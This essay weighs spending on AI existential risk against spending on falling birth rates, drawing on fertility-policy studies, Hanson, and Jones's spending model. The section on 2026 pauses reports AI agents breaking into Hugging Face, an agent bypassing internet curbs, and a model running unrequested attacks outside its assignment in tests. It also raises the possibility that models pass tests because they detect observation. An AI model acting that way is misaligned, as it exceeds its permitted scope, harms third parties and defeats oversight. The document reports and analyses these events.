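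The second assumption is hard to reconcile with Shulman and Thornley's finding that the United States seriously underspends on preventing catastrophes even if only living Americans count. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, money spent on preventing it does more good than Alexandrie and Eden's score suggests. The third assumption leaves out the effect of population on new ideas, which would make a lasting loss of people worse. The fourth is the weakest, and Alexandrie and Eden themselves call it questionable because technology might completely change how people reproduce.

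The comparison between AI and birth rates depends most on whether a smaller population would ever grow back. A population that stayed 1% smaller forever would lose as many lives as a 1% chance of extinction would in expectation. The fifty-year delay that Spears and colleagues modelled leaves two to four billion people instead of eight billion. If that loss were permanent, it would be as bad on the total view as a 50% to 75% chance of extinction, which is far above most estimates of the risk from AI.

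If the population did grow back until resources limited it again, the decline would mainly cause a delay. Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate that every year of delay in settling other galaxies puts 0.00000002% of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. On that estimate, an 800-year delay would be about as bad as a one-in-six-million chance of extinction. High-fertility groups are the best reason both to expect such a recovery and to doubt that low birth rates could end humanity. Someone who takes the total view and trusts that argument should therefore rank AI far above depopulation, but someone who thinks those groups will also shrink has a serious case for ranking depopulation first.

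## What additional effort can achieve, and when

A donor has to consider what her money would change as well as how much each threat could destroy. Governments have tried to raise birth rates for decades, so there is evidence of how hard that is. Work on AI risk is newer, and its success is difficult to recognise because it aims to prevent something that has never happened.

### What family policy has achieved

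The Nordic countries are the usual model for helping parents combine work and children. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden each spend about twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States, according to Geruso and Spears. Yet in 2019 Sweden and the United States had the same fertility rate, 1.70 children per woman, and Finland's was only 1.35. The Fuller Project reported more recent rates of 1.3 in Finland, 1.4 in Norway and Sweden, and 1.5 in Denmark.

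Governments that openly aim for more births have done no better. South Korea has spent roughly $270 billion, and its fertility rate in 2024 was 0.73. Hungary offers parents large tax breaks and loans, but its rate that year was 1.39, its lowest in more than a decade, according to AEI's *Hungary's Fertility Outcomes Highlight Pro-Natal Policy Limitations*. Of seven other countries that had set a fertility goal, only Bulgaria was meeting its goal in 2025.

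These national figures don't prove that the benefits failed, because fertility might have fallen further without them. The economist Emily Oster notes that it has fallen in Norway, Sweden, Canada and the United States, which limits how large the effect of family support can be. To measure that effect, economists look for cases where a policy reached some families and not others. Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues (2023) reviewed such studies in *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility* and found that more childcare increases the number of children women have over their lives. Cash also raised births in both the short and long run. *Can policies halt the fertility decline?*, by Bergsvik, Fauske and Hart, likewise rejects the fear that the effects are only temporary.

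Economists disagree more about the size of the effect. Kearney and Levine (2026, *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*) think a meaningful increase in fertility would be prohibitively expensive. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, is more hopeful. It published *Monetary Incentives Increase Fertility* (Anders, 2026) and a study of France, *Does Pronatal Policy Work?*

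| Policy | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cash that raises a household's budget by 10% | 0.5% to 4.1% more births | Kearney and Levine |
| Cash worth 4% of GDP per person for each child | 1% more births | Anders |
| Recent cash programmes in 17 countries, averaging 0.7% of GDP | Fertility about 9% higher | Anders |
| Longer paid leave in Austria, California, Norway and Sweden | No change in women's lifetime number of children | Kearney and Levine |
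| $280 billion more for childcare in the United States | Fertility up from 1.62 to 1.64 | Kearney and Levine |
| About 80 years of childcare, tax breaks and payments in France | 0.1 to 0.2 more children per woman | Institute for Family Studies |

The United States would need about 30% more births to raise its fertility rate from 1.62 to 2.1 births per woman. If effects grew in proportion to spending, this would cost about 2.3% of GDP based on the 17-country average, or nearly a quarter of GDP based on the childcare estimate. Neither figure is a good forecast. The 17-country average comes from countries that chose to act and may partly reflect births that parents would have had later anyway, and the childcare estimate rests on a correlation between countries. But the tenfold gap matters because the lower cost is that of an ordinary government programme, while the higher one would be impossible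 to fund.

*Family Policies in Low Fertility Countries* (Gauthier and Gietel-Basten, 2025) points out that some family policies aim at greater equality rather than more births, so it would be unfair to count all of these costs as spending on fertility.

Kearney and Levine think money has so little effect because young adults now give parenthood a lower priority. In a 2023 survey, 71% of Americans said that a career they enjoyed was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, and 26% said the same of having children. A payment that arrives when a woman is 35 may come too late to change the life she has planned. Evidence from Brazil gives this view some support. People who won access to housing credit through a lottery in their twenties later had more children than those who won it in their thirties.

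A policy can help even if it doesn't raise fertility to replacement. If every country achieved an increase like France's, taking the world's long-run fertility rate from 1.66 to 1.8, births in Geruso and Spears's projections would take 150 years longer to fall below 20 million a year. The population would still shrink, but there would be much more time for people to find a lasting remedy, or for AI to make one unnecessary.

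### Borrowing to pay parents

Robin Hanson thinks that large enough payments to parents would solve population decline. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that governments could borrow the money "at no cost or risk", presumably because the extra children would later repay the debt through their taxes.

Whether extra children could repay the subsidy through their taxes depends on what each one costs. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so Anders's 4% is $3,400. If paying that once per child raises births from 100 to 101, the government pays 101 families to get one extra child, at a cost of about $343,000. A lifetime of taxes might cover that, but at 2% interest the debt would grow by about 80% in the first thirty years, and the child would also need schooling and later a pension. On the childcare estimate, with about 3.6 million American births a year, $280 billion a year would buy some 44,000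 extra births at more than $6 million each, which is more than almost anyone pays in tax over a lifetime.

The payments would be a transfer, so parents would gain what taxpayers lost. But if the money produced few extra births, the government would leave its debt to a shrinking workforce. A country could limit that risk by trying large payments in one region first.

Hanson expects cultural resistance to be the main obstacle. He fears that the elites who shape world culture would refuse to cut back on things they value, including gender equality, late marriage, long schooling and intensive parenting. Many people outside any elite also value some of these more than a higher birth rate. Geruso and Spears would instead start with more help for parents and a fairer division of the work of parenting between men and women. Neither approach has yet brought a country back to replacement fertility.

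Coercion has a worse record. China's one-child policy is the best-known example, but Geruso and Spears point out that Chinese fertility had already fallen to nearly 2.5 when the policy began in 1980. They reject the government's claim that the policy prevented 400 million births, though they accept that coercion had some influence alongside social change. China has since abandoned the policy, and its fertility is about 1.25. Geruso and Spears also describe a warning from a public health colleague who saw their ideas and said politicians would use depopulation to justify repression. They took the warning seriously, and so should anyone who wants governments to treat low birth rates as an emergency.

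### What the pauses of 2026 changed

AI developers showed in 2026 that they could stop some of their work, at least briefly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

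A company with strong commercial reasons to release a product held it back because of a safety test, which is evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But OpenAI and Anthropic acted mostly after something had gone wrong, they set their own terms, and their rivals carried on. Google announced its new Gemini 4 Argon during OpenAI's pause (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

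Outside testing has made some dangers measurable. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The test was useful because it found the problem in a simulation. The result also suggests that safety research had not kept up with the models' growing abilities, at least for this behaviour.

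Regulation has changed less. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September, but NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

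Nobody has measured how far any of this lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. A researcher can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but not how many takeovers the test prevented. A model might also pass because it detects that people are watching. The pauses provided weeks of extra time, and their value depends on what the companies learned and whether the new safeguards work.

Fertility policy has a small, measured effect, while the effect of AI safety work is unknown. That effect may not be small, so it would be a mistake to rank AI lower merely because its uncertainty is easier to see. It would also be a mistake to assume that a dollar spent on AI safety achieves much because the danger is great.

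### Where the money already goes

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026), much of it in data centres for AI. Spending on safety is harder to count, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. But even $7 billion a year for safety work would be only about 1% of the four companies' planned investment.

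Birth rates look much less neglected, since governments in rich countries routinely fund family benefits. At the costs worked out above, adding ten million dollars to those benefits would lead to only about thirty more births on Anders's estimate and fewer than two on the childcare estimate.

Research into why birth rates fall is a small field that can be a good investment even when the policies it studies are expensive and disappointing. Geruso and Spears say that no theory fits all the facts. For example, the difficulty of combining paid work and children can't explain why fertility is below replacement in southern India, where most women don't work for pay. Musk's $10 million gift for their research was about one 27,000th of what South Korea has spent on trying to raise births. Suppose another $10 million had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a programme as large as South Korea's 10%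 more effective. The expected gain would be $27 million, although the one-in-a-thousand chance and the 10% are invented for illustration.

### Leaving slow risks to later generations

If population decline will do its worst damage after 2200, a simple case can be made for leaving it alone for now. People in 2100 will probably be richer than we are. They will also know whether advanced AI arrived, whether the Amish population kept growing and whether fertility recovered by itself. Money spent now on a problem that never materialises can't be spent on an urgent one.

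Geruso and Spears reply that waiting also has drawbacks. Population momentum delays the effect of any remedy by decades, and a low-fertility trap could make it harder for a remedy to work. They add that people tend to regard the population they are used to as about right, so a smaller humanity might never want to grow back and could at best stop shrinking. If so, stopping the decline earlier would leave the population permanently larger.

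Geruso and Spears also argue by analogy with climate science. Lyndon Johnson's White House recognised in the 1960s that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would change the climate. Scientists then couldn't have designed today's energy policies, but governments are achieving more now because research began at that time. When Geruso and Spears wrote, depopulation was about sixty years away, roughly the same gap as between the 1960s and today's energy policies.

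The analogy between population decline and climate change is fair, but less encouraging than its proponents suggest. After sixty years of warning, governments still aren't cutting emissions fast enough to meet their own targets. Climate scientists knew the cause from the start, whereas demographers don't know why people want fewer children. If the world's population peaks in the 2050s, as the lower projections have it, governments have only half as long to prepare for the decline as they have had to act on climate change.

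A stronger reason to begin early is that the experiments take decades. Kearney and Levine argue that a policy has to reach people as they set out on adult life. Suppose a government offers something new to women who turn 18 in 2027. Nobody will know how many children those women end up having until about 2054. If that policy fails, the results of a second attempt will arrive in the early 2080s, and those of a third after 2100. Later generations will be richer, but they can't speed up the experiments, because each one lasts as long as a woman's childbearing years.

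None of this requires spending hundreds of billions now. It is reasonable to delay an expensive programme that may not work, but there is little reason to delay research and trials, which are cheap and take a long time to produce results.

### Hanson's advice on AI in 2019

In 2019 Hanson argued for waiting to work on AI safety. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several, and that people would know more and have more resources later. He also argued that useful safety work usually starts from actual designs. He compared building a field of AI safety so early to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field to study nuclear war.

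He allowed one exception. If AI could arrive in a single leap at an unpredictable moment, with an average wait of 200 years, there would be a 0.5% chance of it arriving next year, which is high enough to justify preparing at once. But he thought such a leap unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small steps. If progress is steady and we are only halfway there, we can be fairly sure that we won't get there within five years. He also expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late to act.

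Seven years later, his account of how AI progresses looks more accurate than his dates. METR's measurements show abilities growing quickly but fairly steadily, with no single leap. The break-in at Hugging Face was the sort of early sign he predicted. Nobody can yet prove his estimate wrong, because human-level AI hasn't arrived. But the 2026 expert panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and recent progress would have to stall for a very long time for AGI to take several centuries.

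AI risk now meets Hanson's own test for when to work on a problem. Researchers have actual systems to examine, and training a new generation of specialists may take about as long as the time remaining. If everyone had followed his advice in 2019, fewer people would have known how to test a dangerous model when one appeared.

Someone who delays acting on birth rates is less likely to be surprised in this way. The UN's population projections have been accurate to within about 5% over three decades, and a country can't lose half its people overnight. The danger is that a remedy will take longer to find than anyone expects.

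### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much the United States should spend on reducing this risk if its people cared only about themselves. He begins with COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit it, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. How much to spend depends on how much of the risk money can remove. The model works like this:

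1. If nobody spends anything, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*₀ at the end of *T* years.
2. Spending can remove at most a fraction *φ* of that risk. One full year's GDP would remove a fraction *ξ* of the removable part.
3. If society spends a share *s* of GDP every year, the remaining risk is *δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^(*sT*)).
4. Society chooses the *s* at which one more dollar is worth as much for reducing risk as for consumption.

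In Jones's baseline, *δ*₀ is 1%, *φ* and *ξ* are both one half and *T* is ten years. His answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
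| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the best amount was zero in only an eighth of the simulations.

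The baseline calculation in this draft, which dates from March 2025, seems to contain an error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equation appears to compare this benefit with the cost of one year's spending instead of all ten. If the full cost is counted, the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero, and the first dollar pays for itself only if the risk is above about 2.5%. Whether to spend anything would therefore depend on whether one believes the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% or the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

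That conclusion would be too gloomy, however, because it relies on Jones's assumption about effectiveness. He assumes that removing half of the removable risk takes a whole year's GDP, roughly $29 trillion. At that rate, $400 billion would lower the total risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that a package costing less than $400 billion, which also covers pandemics and nuclear war, would lower risk by 0.1 percentage points, about twenty times as much. They don't prove their figure either, but the first few billion dollars spent on a young field ought to achieve far more per dollar than the last few trillion. If so, some spending is worthwhile even when the risk is low.

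Jones's method could justify almost no effort against depopulation, because it counts only the deaths of people now alive. Only the version that gives weight to future generations could be applied to both AI and depopulation, and its result would depend on how many future people it counted.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Critics of AI safety often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. If so, it might distract them from birth rates too. In his 2019 interview, Hanson complained that far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future focused on AI. He wanted more of them to study other scenarios, roughly in proportion to how likely each is.

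*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

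The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

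The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't use up a fixed supply of worry. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, on LessWrong, treats the claim of distraction as refuted. That goes further than the experiments allow, because they measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, not what happens to budgets, careers or laws after years of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about funding and regulators' attention.

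A shift in funding would not by itself show that existential warnings caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the charge that these warnings fuel hype and investment, and finds a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people more worried about existential risk.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about demography. All the headlines were about AI, and a person who becomes more afraid of it may worry about its other dangers as well. Those dangers also share some remedies, since a law that makes companies test their models can catch both bias and dangerous abilities. Falling birth rates are a different subject with different remedies. Concern about AI might not affect concern about births, or might lower it by persuading people that the world of 2100 isn't worth planning for, as Scott Alexander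 half suggests.

Direct competition between work on AI and work on population decline probably matters most among the few researchers and donors who think about humanity's distant future. An economist who spends ten years on AI can't spend them on fertility, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both. But a government doesn't have to neglect one to pay for the other, because a health ministry that pays for childcare and an institute that tests AI models need different staff and can easily have separate budgets.
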